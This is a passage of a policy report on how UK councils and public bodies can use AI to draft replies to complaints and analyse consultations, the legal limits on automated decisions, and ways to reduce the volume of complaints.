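### AI for the people who answer

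Staff at Newham Hospital in east London used Microsoft Copilot to help write replies to patients' complaints in a six-month pilot, according to HTN's *Barts Health NHS Trust shares 6-month AI pilot in handling patient complaints*. The time they spent drafting letters fell by more than half, and the hospital reopened significantly fewer cases and could respond to patients faster. Staff still led the investigations and approved every reply.

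This is the most relevant UK result so far, but the trust gave neither the number of complaints nor a comparison with similar hospitals. Drafting also took only 55 of the 270 minutes in the invented timetable for Dennis's long complaint, so halving that time would save about 28 minutes, less than a third of the 90 that the long version added. The fall in reopened cases may matter more, because each reopened case brings another round of letters.

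Much larger savings are possible when staff need to find common themes but do not have to reply to each person. The government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses in two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, according to Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements*. But MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that some councils that tried AI on responses to local plans needed two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and get usable results. At first, some of the AI's reports also did not show which issues many people had raised and which only a few had.

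General office trials suggest more modest gains. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day with Copilot, though they worked in central offices, not on complaints. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that most users at the Department for Business and Trade saved time, but the evaluation found no evidence of higher productivity. The Work and Pensions trial ended in March 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

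The design of a tool matters as well as the model. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* describes a tool that searches the department's approved statements for passages relevant to an email pasted in by an official, then drafts a reply from them. This makes the reply less likely to contain invented policy. The tool suits a parent's question about the rules on school attendance, but it would not help with a complaint about what happened in a classroom, because somebody has to find that out first.

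The law limits how far a public body can go beyond using AI to draft replies. UK data protection law has safeguards for significant automated decisions about a person that involve no meaningful human input. The body must tell the person about the decision, let them put their case and have a human reconsider it if they ask. Many complaints contain sensitive information, such as health records, and stricter rules apply to automated decisions that rely on it. Approving every draft without reading it does not count as meaningful human input. Rejecting a complaint about a missed bin collection might not count as a significant decision, but ending a disabled child's school transport very probably would.

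Lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer add that AI may overlook a safeguarding or equality issue, and that a human must be able to explain and defend the decision. A University of Warwick briefing on councils' use of AI to sort cases raises similar concerns about discrimination and missing adjustments for disabled people. Summaries carry the same risk. If the software had reduced Maria's letter to "tenant reports mould", an officer who read only the summary would have missed the most important fact, her son's asthma.

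Chatbots on both sides can also make the correspondence longer. Suppose an officer's chatbot turns a two-paragraph answer to Dennis into two pages. Dennis pastes it into his own chatbot, which finds eight statements to dispute, and the officer's chatbot answers all eight. Dennis and the officer can now produce pages faster than they can read them. The ICO already warns that requesters who use AI to answer an authority's letters can end up sending long, complex emails. The letting agent Greg Tsuman told Partington that people still write his firm's replies. A public body could instead let AI draft replies, but limit them to one page and name an officer to phone.

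### Giving people less to complain about

A better first decision can prevent a series of letters. One question from Maria's landlord about the household's health might have led to an inspection in October. Its refusal letter could also have told her about her right to an in-person inspection, so she would not have needed a chatbot to find it. A landlord can change a standard letter within days, but hiring more inspectors or educational psychologists takes years. Many complaints about special needs support will continue until councils have enough of these staff.

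When something has gone wrong, early settlement usually costs less than a full investigation. At £25 an hour, half an hour's work plus Dennis's £40 refund would cost his council £52.50, against £75 for a full investigation before any refund. But the officer also needs to record why the crew missed the bin and why staff closed Dennis's reports, or the council will end up paying other residents for the same failures.

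Housing associations do better than councils at putting things right before a complaint reaches the ombudsman. In 2025-26 they had done so in 31% of findings, compared with 12% for councils, according to the Housing Ombudsman. The ombudsman upheld 59% of complaints about associations and 72% about councils. In total, something had gone wrong in 90% of findings about associations and 84% about councils, so the associations were not making fewer mistakes. The ombudsman suggests they may have more flexibility to offer redress early. Councils could copy some of this, for example by letting the officer who answers a complaint approve a small refund without asking a manager.

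The 31% covers residents who went to the ombudsman anyway, so early redress did not prevent those cases from reaching it. The figures exclude residents who accepted an offer and went no further. The ombudsman also found that landlords of the same type often differed more from each other than housing associations did from councils, so being a council does not fully explain why a council settles few complaints early.

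For information requests, a public body can publish the answer before anyone asks. If Dennis's council put monthly figures for missed collections in each ward on its website, he or his chatbot could look them up. The ICO suggests using AI to identify and publish records that people often request. mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where people make FOI requests in public, so others can find the answers. Publishing can't help someone who needs their own care records or an answer to a personal grievance.

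Planning objections need a different solution, because residents may believe the side with more letters wins. If they do, both sides have a reason to send as many as a chatbot can write. mySociety would prefer councils to bring people together earlier to work out what they can all accept. Meanwhile, a council can tell residents that 200 copies of the same point carry no more weight than one.

### What governments could prepare now

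Schmitz and colleagues think that either friction or extra capacity could stop most surges from overwhelming a service. Friction is the fastest to introduce, but it tends to keep out people who are poor, vulnerable or less confident with technology. They expect governments to turn to it anyway, because by the time a service is struggling it is too late to redesign it. They recommend three preparations:

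- Check which services are most exposed. The warning signs are a valuable reward for success and paperwork that used to put people off.
- Plan how to add digital identity to those services. It would let a body enforce a cap per person automatically, and fill in details it already holds so that people have less to type.
- Find out which responses the law allows, such as fees, limits on free text and AI in casework.

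The legal review would be useful to UK councils straight away, since some have already set their own conditions for AI-assisted complaints. Digital identity would help them less, because it limits the number of submissions one person can make but not their length. A form with four clear questions and an officer with the authority to phone and settle would do more to deal with a long complaint from a single resident, and a council could start using both next month.
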